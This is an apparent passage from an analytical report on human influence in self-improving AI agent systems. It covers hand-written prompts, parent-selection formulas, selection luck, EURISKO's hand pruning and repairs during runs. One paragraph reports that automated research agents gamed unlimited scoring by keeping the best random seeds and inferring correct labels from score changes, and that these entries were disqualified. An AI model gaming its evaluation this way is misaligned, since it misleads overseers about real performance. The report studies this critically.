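The starting agent's editing tool has no argument with that name. An agent probably invented it in an earlier trial while adding line-by-line editing, and when the definition failed, a researcher probably put the faulty example into the prompt. The problem may have arisen on Polyglot because o3-mini had to use tools that Claude had written, and o3-mini's service may have accepted fewer settings than Claude's.

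The passage is effectively a manual bug fix. A person finds a fault and adds a warning to the prompt so that the run produces fewer broken versions. A short program that checks every new definition and removes forbidden settings could have had much the same effect. The prompt is less reliable because the warning goes to o1, while the parent writes the code. The warning helps only if o1 passes it on in the ticket or designs a tool that avoids the problem.

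The passage was also an intervention if the researchers added it partway through the reported run, because they would then have been repairing that run. If they added it after preliminary tests and then started the reported run from scratch, it was a starting condition, like the rest of the prompt. The paper calls it an additional prompt for the Polyglot experiments and gives no date or reason. It also does not report how many versions failed because of bad definitions, or whether all three Polyglot runs used the same text. The passage was more likely a starting condition, because Zhang and colleagues describe DGM's improvement as free of human intervention, but the paper does not confirm this.

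### Promptbreeder's editable mutation prompts

DGM's agents could not rewrite the diagnosis prompt, but an older system, Promptbreeder, could rewrite some of its own change instructions. Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023 to evolve prompts instead of code. Each member of its population contains task prompts, which tell a language model how to approach a set of problems, and a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite a task prompt. Two members compete on a sample of problems, and a changed copy of the winner replaces the loser.

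People supplied Promptbreeder with a list of mutation prompts and a list of "thinking styles", which are short suggestions for approaching a problem, such as breaking it into smaller parts. To create the first task prompts, Promptbreeder joins a mutation prompt, a thinking style and a plain description of the problem, and has the model continue the text. The model also rewrites the mutation prompts during the run, but one way of doing this relies on a fixed request, written by Fernando and colleagues, to summarize and improve the instruction.

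In their ablations, Fernando and colleagues switched off these components one at a time, and nearly every removal made the results worse. An exception was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where choosing the initial mutation prompts at random from the hand-written list hurt performance. The largest loss came from replacing the varied first prompts with the plain problem description. Those first prompts draw on both hand-written lists, so the most valuable component also used the most human text. The ablations do not compare good lists with poor ones, so they cannot show how much the quality of the human text mattered.

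### Hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds editable instructions to DGM. Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers. The newer paper describes DGM's diagnosis step as a bottleneck because the agents cannot modify it. Its system, DGM-H, replaces that step with a "hyperagent", a single program made up of a task agent that works on the problems and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including its own code.

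The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder. It also gets the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. People choose the tests, the base model, the number of iterations and the rule for selecting parents, and the agents cannot change any of these in the main experiments.

Zhang and colleagues compared DGM-H with two versions of DGM on tasks outside coding. The first kept the coding prompt. For the second, DGM-custom, the researchers adapted the prompt by hand, replacing the GitHub issue, the attempted fix and the private tests with the task agent's code, a description of the task and a report of the results.

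One task was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training. Agents practiced by writing a reward for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each system had five runs of 100 iterations. The table gives median test scores from the paper's 3 November 2026 version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

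| System | Change instruction | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM | Fixed, for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | Fixed, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with a frozen meta agent | One line, fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H | One line, editable | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

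The difference between DGM and DGM-custom is the best evidence here that a hand-written change instruction matters. The researchers changed the instruction's text and the material it includes. Both medians rose from zero, and both increases were statistically significant.

Most of the rise in paper review, though, came from fixing the answer format. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The 0.5 follows from a log entry in the paper, which reports that one version accepted 25% of the papers it judged, including 38% of those the conferences had accepted and 12% of those they had rejected. If p is the share of papers the conferences accepted, then 0.38p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.25, so p = 0.5. DGM-custom's 0.590 is only about nine points better than guessing, and DGM-H's 0.710 is about 21 points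 better. The adapted prompt may have helped mainly by including the task agent's code and results, which would have made the format error easy to spot.

A default reward based only on height makes the robot stand still as tall as it can. This scores 0.348, the same as DGM-custom's median robot score. DGM-H's agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

DGM-H had the higher median on both tasks. Neither difference from DGM-custom is statistically significant, but that means little with only five runs each. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. If each pair consists of two runs, DGM-H would have had to score higher in all five pairs to get a p-value below 0.05, even in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test could not have gone that low. The results suggest that DGM-H can do about as well as DGM-custom, whose prompt researchers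 adapted for the task. However, DGM-H's meta agent can also read the results of all earlier versions, and this extra information may explain some of its performance.

The one-line instruction was not enough by itself. With the meta agent frozen in its first form, DGM-H stayed at 0.0 on paper review. In the full runs, the agents built up their own guidance by adding a program that tracks scores over time and a memory file for notes. In one note, an agent recorded that one version had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers and that another was better balanced, and suggested combining the two. In DGM, people wrote the advice on what to try before the run, so they could not base it on the run's results.

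DGM-H has less of an advantage in coding, which the original prompt was written for. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to a median of 26.7%, with a confidence interval of 23.1% to 28.0%. DGM scored 30.7%, which is above that interval but comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues call the gains comparable, which is fair, since DGM-H gained 18.3 points and DGM gained 16.5. But while DGM-H had less human help than DGM in its instruction, it had more in its tools, because its first editing tool could already replace a string and show selected lines.

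The researchers also tested whether an agent that had learned to improve other agents on these tasks could do so in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents from earlier runs and gave them 50 iterations. The DGM-custom meta agents produced a median gain of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for those from DGM-H. Nearly all of the DGM-H gain came from the meta agent, which produced a gain of 0.620 when transferred alone, compared with 0.100 for the task agent alone. The adapted prompt thus did not give DGM-custom a general skill at improving agents.

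Here too the starting score was zero because the answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.630 comes from learning the right format. With 200 iterations and an editable meta agent, a fresh DGM-H reached 0.610 and one that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640, but the difference is not significant. The transferred procedure seems to save time more than it raises the final score.

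### Nine agents with directions and nine without

The systems in *Hyperagents* differ in more than the human text. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a more direct comparison between agents with and without human guidance. These agents look for better ways to train another model. They do not rewrite themselves, and their own base model, Claude Opus 4.6, stays the same. The comparison is still relevant because they have to decide what to try next, as o1 does in DGM.

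The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong student's score after training with the teacher's labels, and c is the same student's score after training with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

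They then ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent had its own protected workspace, shared its findings and code with its team, and could submit as many solutions for scoring as it liked. In the directed team, the researchers used each agent's prompt to suggest a different starting point, which they deliberately kept vague. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the project, gives two examples: using interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and thinking about giving some training examples more weight than others. Agents in the undirected team had to find their own starting points.

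The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97, which was 0.74 above the human baseline, after 800 agent-hours and at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic says only that the undirected team scored almost triple the baseline, or just under 0.69. The directions were probably only a sentence or two per agent, but without them the gain over the baseline shrank by at least 0.28, or 38%.

Loss of variety probably explains much of the gap. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

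H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given time. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine in the same family would have zero. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents stayed more spread out, so the team tried more kinds of solution.

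This is weaker evidence than eighteen independent agents would provide, because agents in a team read each other's findings. One lucky discovery can raise the scores of all nine, so the experiment is closer to one run per setting than to nine. Unlimited scoring also let some agents try many random seeds and keep the best, and let some work out correct labels from changes in their scores. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. The best method also reached 0.94 on a new mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one, but there is no matching result for the undirected team.

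More detailed guidance made things worse during development. Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose ideas, make a plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full and analyze the results. Agents with no set workflow did better. They could test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment first, while the fixed steps pushed agents into full training too early. Progress was also much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas belonged to the same few families, and others sounded good but failed in practice. These findings come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

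The benefit of human directions did not reappear in a later study. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of these ideas faithfully before trying to improve it, and could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly. Giving five agents five different human directions did not help either.

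Several differences could explain why the results disagree. The later agents were more capable, and all began with a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared, so even the undirected ones had plenty of ideas. The directions were also specific proposals, unlike the vague hints in the earlier study. Variety also mattered less for these problems: according to Anthropic's summary, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, and the agents still made progress by refining it. Human directions therefore seem most useful when agents would otherwise share a poor starting point.

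Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but that conclusion applies only to the choice of direction. Every agent in both groups still received the same briefing, written by people, which defined the fault, named the benchmarks and set the rules.

### Autoresearch and its one text file

In some systems the instruction covers nearly everything. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has three main files. One prepares the data and stays fixed. Another, about 630 lines long, trains a small language model, and a coding agent edits this file to improve the model. The third, `program.md`, contains the human's instructions in ordinary English. Karpathy calls it "the research org code", according to techntrek (2026).

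In *karpathy/autoresearch*, Low compares `program.md` to a brief for a graduate student. The agent's instructions are to change the training code, run it for five minutes and read the result, then save the change if the result is better and restore the old code if not. The agent should fix simple crashes, give up on fundamental ones and never stop to ask a human. Unlike DGM's agents, the autoresearch agent decides for itself which versions to keep by following these instructions, so a person who edits the file can change both what the agent tries and what it keeps.

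*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, includes a chart of a run in which an agent did 83 experiments and kept the changes from 15 of them. Most of those changes adjusted settings, such as using a smaller batch of training data per step. As with Wen and colleagues' agents, this is automated research rather than self-modification, because the agent improves another model and doesn't change its own code.

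The file also prescribes a workflow, which Wen and colleagues found harmful for their agents. Autoresearch may suffer less from this, because a five-minute run is already a small experiment. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, built a similar system and lists `program.md` as one of four things an experimenter can vary, along with the agent, the code and the agent's memory. The first three sets of experiments compared different agents and faulty scoring functions. In the first set, GPT-5.5 beat a baseline that picked settings at random, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than it. The choice of agent can therefore decide whether such a loop works at all. To measure the text's contribution, Saponati would have to rewrite the file while keeping the agent fixed.

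## Rules and judgments that decide which versions survive

Many of the changes that a model proposes are useless or harmful, so every run needs a way to decide which versions to keep. People can use a standing rule or prune by hand during the run. Anyone with the code can reapply a standing rule, or replace it and see what changes. Pruning by hand is much harder to repeat because it depends on what one person noticed and liked at the time.

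### DGM's validity check and staged tests

As far as its paper shows, DGM prunes only by standing rule. Zhang and colleagues set the outer loop to discard a version only if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 generated versions (51.3%) kept this basic ability, and the other 39 could never become parents. If a small typing error broke a version that contained a good idea, the run lost the idea too. The agents could not loosen the check, because it belonged to the fixed outer loop.

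The check uses ten SWE-bench tasks. Versions that pass it attempt another 50, and a few then attempt 140 more. To qualify for those 140, a version must have solved over 40% of the first 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive. Zhang and colleagues call the 40% threshold a heuristic and chose it after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs. The reported run therefore drew on human experience with earlier runs, but they report little else about those runs.

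The threshold saved a lot of money. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all 41 working versions on the extra 140 would have cost about $33,000, more than the entire run. The threshold also determined the accuracy of the scores that the outer loop used when choosing parents, though it did not remove any version from the archive.

The equivalent rule for Polyglot is cruder. A version has to solve more than 40% of ten tasks, which means at least five, before the outer loop tests it on 50. A version that solves 40% of such tasks in the long run would pass only 37% of the time. The best Polyglot versions scored about 40%, so the rule would exclude a version this good from the larger test more often than not.

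People also chose the tasks. All ten tasks in the first check come from Django, a framework for building websites. The full set of 200 has 153 from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The benchmark's other nine projects did not affect which versions did well in the run.

### The formula for choosing parents

A version can stay in DGM's archive forever without having any offspring. The outer loop gives each version a weight, and the chance of drawing it as a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

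weight = [1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + working children)]

The score is the fraction of tasks solved. Working children are direct offspring that can still edit code, and taking their number into account steers the run toward versions it has explored less.

A version that scores 50% and has four working children has a first factor of 0.5 and a second factor of 1/5, so its weight is 0.100. A version that scores 30% and has no children has factors of 0.119 and 1, so its weight is 0.119. The outer loop will therefore pick the lower-scoring version slightly more often.

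Children that fail the validity check don't lower their parent's weight. If all four children of the 50% version had failed, its weight would still be 0.500, five times its weight with four valid children. This gives a strong parent more chances after a run of bad luck, but it also lets the outer loop keep spending money on a parent whose edits usually break something.

Zhang and colleagues also set the two constants, 10 and 0.5, which suit the scores that DGM reached in 2025. A rise from 30% to 40% more than doubles the first factor, from 0.119 to 0.269, while a rise from 80% to 90% increases it by only 3%. With a current base model that starts at 80%, the same formula would give better versions hardly any advantage, and selection would depend almost entirely on the number of children. Anyone who reuses the rule with a newer model would probably have to choose new constants.

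### DGM with other selection rules

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by replacing it and rerunning DGM from the same starting agent. One alternative always picked the best version so far. Another kept only the latest version that could still edit code, so there was no archive to choose from.

| Rule for choosing the parent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
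| Weighted draw from the full archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, DGM gained 30.0 points when it kept the full archive, 19.7 when it kept only the best version and 3.0 when it kept only the latest. On Polyglot, keeping only the latest version produced no gain, since one poor edit then becomes the basis for every later one. In the SWE-bench run that kept only the latest version, just 32.5% of versions could still edit code.

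Having an unchanging agent make all the edits lowered the SWE-bench score to 39.0%, and replacing the weighted draw with "always the best" lowered it by about as much. The weighted draw, a rule that people wrote and the agents could not change, thus seems to have mattered about as much as the self-modification.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so each alternative rule was probably run only once per benchmark. The gap between the SWE-bench scores of 50.0% and 39.7% is about two standard errors if both scores come from 200 tasks, but only about one if they come from 60. It is hard to tell which applies, because 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of either 200 or 60.

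### SICA's price for time and money

SICA always selects the best version, as judged by a utility formula that combines benchmark score, cost and time. Under the formula's weights, saving one dollar per task counts as much as saving 30 seconds or scoring five points higher. Robeyns and colleagues chose these weights before the run, and a team that cared less about speed would have chosen different ones.

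The prices can change which version makes the next edit. The table compares two late versions from the published results. The utilities are approximate because they weight the four benchmarks equally and leave out the timeout penalty.

| Version | Average score | SWE-bench score | Cost per task | Time per task | Approximate utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 12 | 59.3% | 44% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.670 |
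| Iteration 14 | 62.0% | 53% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.657 |

Iteration 14, which has the paper's headline score of 53%, would have been the best version so far on score alone and would have written the next one. Iteration 12 has slightly higher utility because it is cheaper and faster, so iteration 14 may not have been the parent of the version that followed it. The two utilities are close enough that the time penalty could reverse their order.

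In SICA, the version that makes the next edit can read the code and results of all earlier versions, so it can still use ideas from versions that the rule never selected as parents.

### Judging a version by its descendants

DGM and SICA both treat a high score as a sign that a version will make good edits. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that it is a weak sign. Their system, HGM, scores a version by the results of its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and everything that descends from it:

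clade score = tasks solved by the version and its descendants / tasks attempted by the version and its descendants

Suppose one version solves 20 of 50 tasks, and its two children solve 30 and 28. Its clade score is 78/150, or 52%. Another version solves 25 of 50, but its children solve only 15 and 17, so its clade score is 57/150, or 38%. SICA would rank the second version above the first as a parent, whereas HGM would usually rank the first higher.

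HGM picks parents with some randomness, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a number from the range of success rates that fit its clade's results so far, and the version with the highest number becomes the parent. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes wins even if its average is low. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and HGM settles on the leading clades.

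HGM also chooses separately between creating a new version and testing an existing one on one more task. A formula with another hand-set constant controls this choice, and with 800 tests it allows about 55 versions. Unlike in DGM, a version that fails its first few tasks does not use up a fixed quota of tests.

To check the idea, Wang and colleagues measured how well each system's criterion correlated with the best score among a version's later descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for DGM's criterion, 0.444 for SICA's and 0.778 for HGM's. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. With equal weights, the three are much closer, at 0.406, 0.444 and 0.512. On Polyglot, HGM's criterion was well ahead under both weightings. One weakness of the comparison is that the best score is partly luck, and versions with more descendants have more chances of a lucky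 score.

A direct comparison of the three systems used the same starting agent and allowed each 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% |

HGM leads DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, the number of different tasks on DGM's two Polyglot lists. If that is the set, HGM leads by two tasks there as well. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. HGM has a clearer advantage in computing time, having used 517 processor hours on SWE-bench compared with DGM's 1,231.

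DGM beat SICA by only two tasks on SWE-bench and one on Polyglot, so this comparison gives little support to the ten-point advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for the archive over "always the best". The newer experiment used different base models and a starting agent that already scored 40%, which may have left the rule less room to matter. SICA also hit repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the model. A rule that always returns to the best version can get stuck if that version cannot finish an edit.

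Time limits also prune versions, and can remove a slow but capable one just as the validity check removes a broken one. For a later, larger run, Wang and colleagues raised the limit on each edit and each task from one hour to five because they were concerned that the shorter limit might eliminate strong agents too early.

### The luck of the best survivor

Most papers report the score of the best version, and a version can come out best partly because it was lucky. Suppose that 40 versions all solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and the outer loop tests each of them on 60 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 40% with a standard error of

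√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

or 6.3 points. The highest of 40 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 40 + 2.16 × 6.3, or 54%. No version is any better than the others, but a reader who sees only the best score would think that the run had gained 14 points.

This example assumes that every task is equally uncertain. Real benchmarks contain some tasks that an agent nearly always solves and others that it never solves, so luck affects the score less. If an agent were certain to solve 12 of the 60 tasks, certain to fail 24, and had a 50% chance on each of the other 24, the average would still be 40%, but the best of 40 versions would score about 49%.

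Fresh tasks remove the bias. If the outer loop picks the 54% version and tests it on 140 tasks that played no part in the choice, its expected score is 40%, because its luck on the first 60 does not carry over. DGM's larger test does not work this way. Its 200 tasks include the 60 that earned the version its place there, so the expected score is

(60 × 54% + 140 × 40%) / 200 = 44%

About four of the 14 points due to luck remain. Choosing the highest scorer at the end, among the versions with a 200-task result, can add a little more luck.

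Scoring both the starting agent and the best agent only on the 140 tasks outside the first 60 would remove the luck from the earlier stage. Both agents would have to take the same 140 tasks, because these contain no Sphinx problems and may be easier or harder than the first 60.

For DGM's main result, the bias is probably small. If none of the 41 working versions had been better than the starting agent's 20.0%, the highest score by luck would have been about 31% on 60 tasks and 23% on 200. Luck cannot explain a score of 50.0%, though it could account for a few points of the rise. The bias matters much more for the run that kept only the latest version, which ended at 23.0%. Luck alone would give about the same score, so there is no good evidence that this run improved the agent.

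Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem in HGM. The system runs many tests at once, and easy tasks tend to finish first, so a new version's early results come mostly from easy tasks. Many versions succeeded on their first ten tasks, and then their success rates dropped quickly. The effect had nearly disappeared after 50 tests. A rule that pruned after ten tests would have selected versions partly by which tasks happened to finish first.

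They also tested their best agent on fresh tasks. In the larger run, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks that the run had never used, taken from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the starting agent scored 34.8% and the final agent 40.1%. The gain fell from 8.2 points to 5.3, but the fresh tasks were harder, and both gains are 15% of the starting score. Selection does not seem to have inflated the result by much, although the final agent solved only 11 more of the fresh tasks than the starting agent.

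### Lenat's morning reviews of EURISKO

All of these biases come from rules that a reader can look up and recalculate, which is not possible when people prune by hand. The most instructive case of hand pruning comes from Douglas Lenat's work. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, built without a language model, that changed its own heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas. The program stored each concept and each heuristic as a "unit", a short structured record, and this shared format let heuristics modify one another.

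Lenat applied EURISKO to the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets then fight. The rules fill more than 100 pages. EURISKO's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and a new fleet from EURISKO won again in 1982.

Before EURISKO started, people added 146 units by hand to describe the game and three heuristics for managing simulated battles. Lenat also supplied a first fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then varied the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Much of the pruning was automatic. For example, the program lowered the value of energy guns from 500 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, after many simulations in which ships with enough armor were immune to them.

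But Lenat also pruned by hand. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". EURISKO then continued from the edited state, so this report counts these edits as interventions in one long run. By the time of the paper, the program had spent 1,300 hours on the game, which would mean around 100 reviews, or fewer if several machines were running on the same night.

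Deleting invalid heuristics is close to what DGM's validity check does. The other criteria are matters of taste, and rewarding heuristics that the reviewer understands could work against a good one that he could not follow. These judgments would be very hard to write down as a rule and apply to a second run.

Lenat put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the importance of the rest, and he sometimes caught errors in the design rules that EURISKO would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time.

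The fleets support the claim that EURISKO contributed a lot. Lenat's first fleet was close to what most other players brought to the tournament, about twenty large ships with one huge gun each. The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. If Lenat had only steered the program toward designs he already favored, the winning fleet would probably have been more like his first.

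Lenat's account does not make clear who made some of the discoveries. One of the fleet's oddest ships was tiny, unarmored and so agile that normal weapons could not hit it. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side because the enemy kept missing it. Lenat writes that its usefulness "was apprehended" at this point, which could mean by the program or by him. He also helped at the tournament. In the 1981 final, he told his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave only this ship in front, repair the others and begin again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

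The 60/40 split is an estimate. To measure the effect of the reviews, Lenat would have needed a second run without them, and he reports none. If, as his explanation suggests, EURISKO would eventually have corrected its own errors, the reviews mainly saved time, and a run without them might have reached a similar fleet later. Because the tournament had a fixed date, the time saved could still have decided whether EURISKO won.

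EURISKO kept part of the record needed for this comparison. Each unit had a field for its time of creation and another for its creator, which was either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it, so a reader of the final program could tell units entered by people from those made by the machine. Lenat describes no equivalent record of the heuristics he deleted.

Lenat also let EURISKO rewrite its own control structure, roughly its outer loop, by storing it as units. According to Lenat, these rewrites always resulted in bugs. DGM's agents cannot change its outer loop, which avoids that problem but leaves all the rules for survival to people.

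### Later criticism of AM and EURISKO

Later writers have disagreed about how much credit EURISKO deserves. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* repeats the 60/40 estimate and puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. No one could have examined that many battles closely, so the morning reviews can have covered only a small part of the program's work. But the reviews dealt with the heuristics the program drew from the battles, and deleting one heuristic could affect thousands of later designs.

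A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 40% of the credit is probably too much for EURISKO, because Lenat won the contest himself and used the program as a tool for tedious simulations. The argument rests mainly on Lenat's interest in promoting his software, which is a reason for caution but weak evidence of what happened in the run. Anyone who holds this view must also explain how a tool for tedious work arrived at a fleet so unlike the one Lenat gave it.

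The same contributor makes a stronger point about AM, the mathematical discovery program that preceded EURISKO. One of AM's rules raised the priority of any task involving a concept that the user had recently mentioned. A person watching AM could therefore have influenced which ideas it pursued just by mentioning a concept, and a log of only deletions and edits would not show this influence.

Researchers had criticized the reporting of AM much earlier. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem, in which researchers build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found its performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it showed interesting and novel behavior, but also a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up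 studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

This is a little hard on Lenat, who did offer an explanation. AM made small changes to programs written in LISP. He argued that these changes often turned one useful mathematical concept into another because LISP and mathematics are closely related. The same kind of change to heuristics almost always produced useless results, so he had to design a new language for them. The success of both programs therefore depended heavily on a representation that a person had chosen. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) agrees that AM's early promise was not borne out, but considers these attempts to explain its problems somewhat unusual in a field that usually dropped projects after a handful of examples.

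An explanation by the program's own author is weaker evidence than an experiment, and for decades outsiders could not run one. According to the Alignment Forum, the fate of EURISKO's code was unknown until after Lenat's death in August 2023, when the original source turned up in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. A version published by seveno4, in *EURISKO*, now runs on Medley Interlisp, a modern edition of the programming environment it was written for. The Traveller material may not all survive, and the title of one announcement, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, goes on to mention the game with a question mark. If it does, someone could let EURISKO design fleets without morning reviews and compare them with the fleet that won in 1981.

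## Repairs, restarts and discarded runs

Lenat reviewed EURISKO whether or not anything had gone wrong. In newer systems, people mostly step in when something breaks, which happens fairly often. A two-week run depends on containers, model providers and test programs, any of which can fail, and the agents often write code that crashes. Whoever keeps the run going has to decide what to fix, what to test again, and when to abandon the run and start over.

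How an intervention can affect the result depends mainly on what it touches:

| What people touch | Example | When it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Restarting a crashed container, or getting around a provider's rate limit (a cap on requests to a model) | When the fault or the repair affects some versions' scores more than others' |
| The agent's code | Correcting an error that stops a version from editing files | When the repaired version or a descendant stays in use |
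| The test or scoring code | Fixing a faulty test, or rejecting a score gained by cheating | When it changes the scores or their order |
| The run as a whole | Going back to an earlier version, restarting, or abandoning the run | When the decision depends on how well the run is going |

### Infrastructure repairs

If a container crashes before a test begins and somebody restarts it, the run continues unaffected, but a fault that lowers a score can change which versions survive. DGM's outer loop discards any version that fails its validity check, and every task has a time limit. If the model provider is slow, a good version could time out and be lost. The operator can override the outer loop by testing that version again, but if they only fix the connection, the outage will have determined which lineage survives.

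Selective retesting can also inflate scores. Suppose a version solves 40% of tasks in the long run, and its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 points. Whenever the score is below 40%, an operator suspects a fault, runs the test again and keeps the second score. Half the time the first score stands, and it averages about 45%. Otherwise the second score replaces it, and that averages 40%. The version's average recorded score is therefore about 42.5%, even though the infrastructure never failed. Retesting after every logged fault, whatever the score, would avoid this.

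Razzhigaev and colleagues describe a fault that could easily have distorted scores. They were developing their agent, Ouroboros, for OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Resetting a virtual machine gave it a new network address, but the agent kept using the old one, so agents running in parallel could act on the wrong machine. The researchers fixed this by checking the address after every reset. Comparing scores from before and after the repair would not have separated improvements in the agent from the effect of the fix.

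The researchers counted infrastructure errors as failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. This probably lowered their score by a few points, but it removed the temptation to retest only the trials that had gone badly.

Rate limits also influenced one of DGM's headline results. Zhang and colleagues tested the Polyglot agents with o3-mini partly to avoid the limits on Claude. They chose the model before the run, so this was not an intervention, but it had a large effect on the reported gain, because the evolved agent hardly improved on the starting agent when both used Claude.

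### Crashes and recoveries in Gödel Agent

A repair to the agent's code has a more direct effect, because every descendant of the repaired version inherits it. No one seems to have measured how much manual repairs help. The nearest evidence comes from *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested an automatic equivalent by removing it.

The agent starts with a simple method for answering questions, in which a model reasons step by step. It then rewrites both this method and its own improvement procedure while running, so a bad edit can crash the program making it. When an operation fails, an error handler stops the current sequence and passes the error message to the next step.

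On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the agent scored 64.2% with the error handler and 49.4% without it. Of the four components that Yin and colleagues removed, the handler made the largest difference. Removing the agent's chance to reason before acting lowered the score by 13.4 points, and the other two removals lowered it by 7.1 and 3.8. A researcher could do much the same job as the handler by copying error messages into the prompt and restarting the loop. In a system without a handler, much of the gain might therefore depend on someone doing this.

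Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often trials went wrong. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of them, and 14% finished with a lower score than the starting method. Four percent ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement procedure.

A falling score is thus a poor reason to intervene. Rolling back the agent at the first drop would have meant intervening in 92 trials, at least 78 of which finished no worse than they started. Stopping after the fifth attempt would also have missed a success in a separate experiment, where the agent was learning the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The agent failed six times to improve its original method, then replaced it with a search algorithm and solved every problem.

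### SICA's early ideas and the case for restarting

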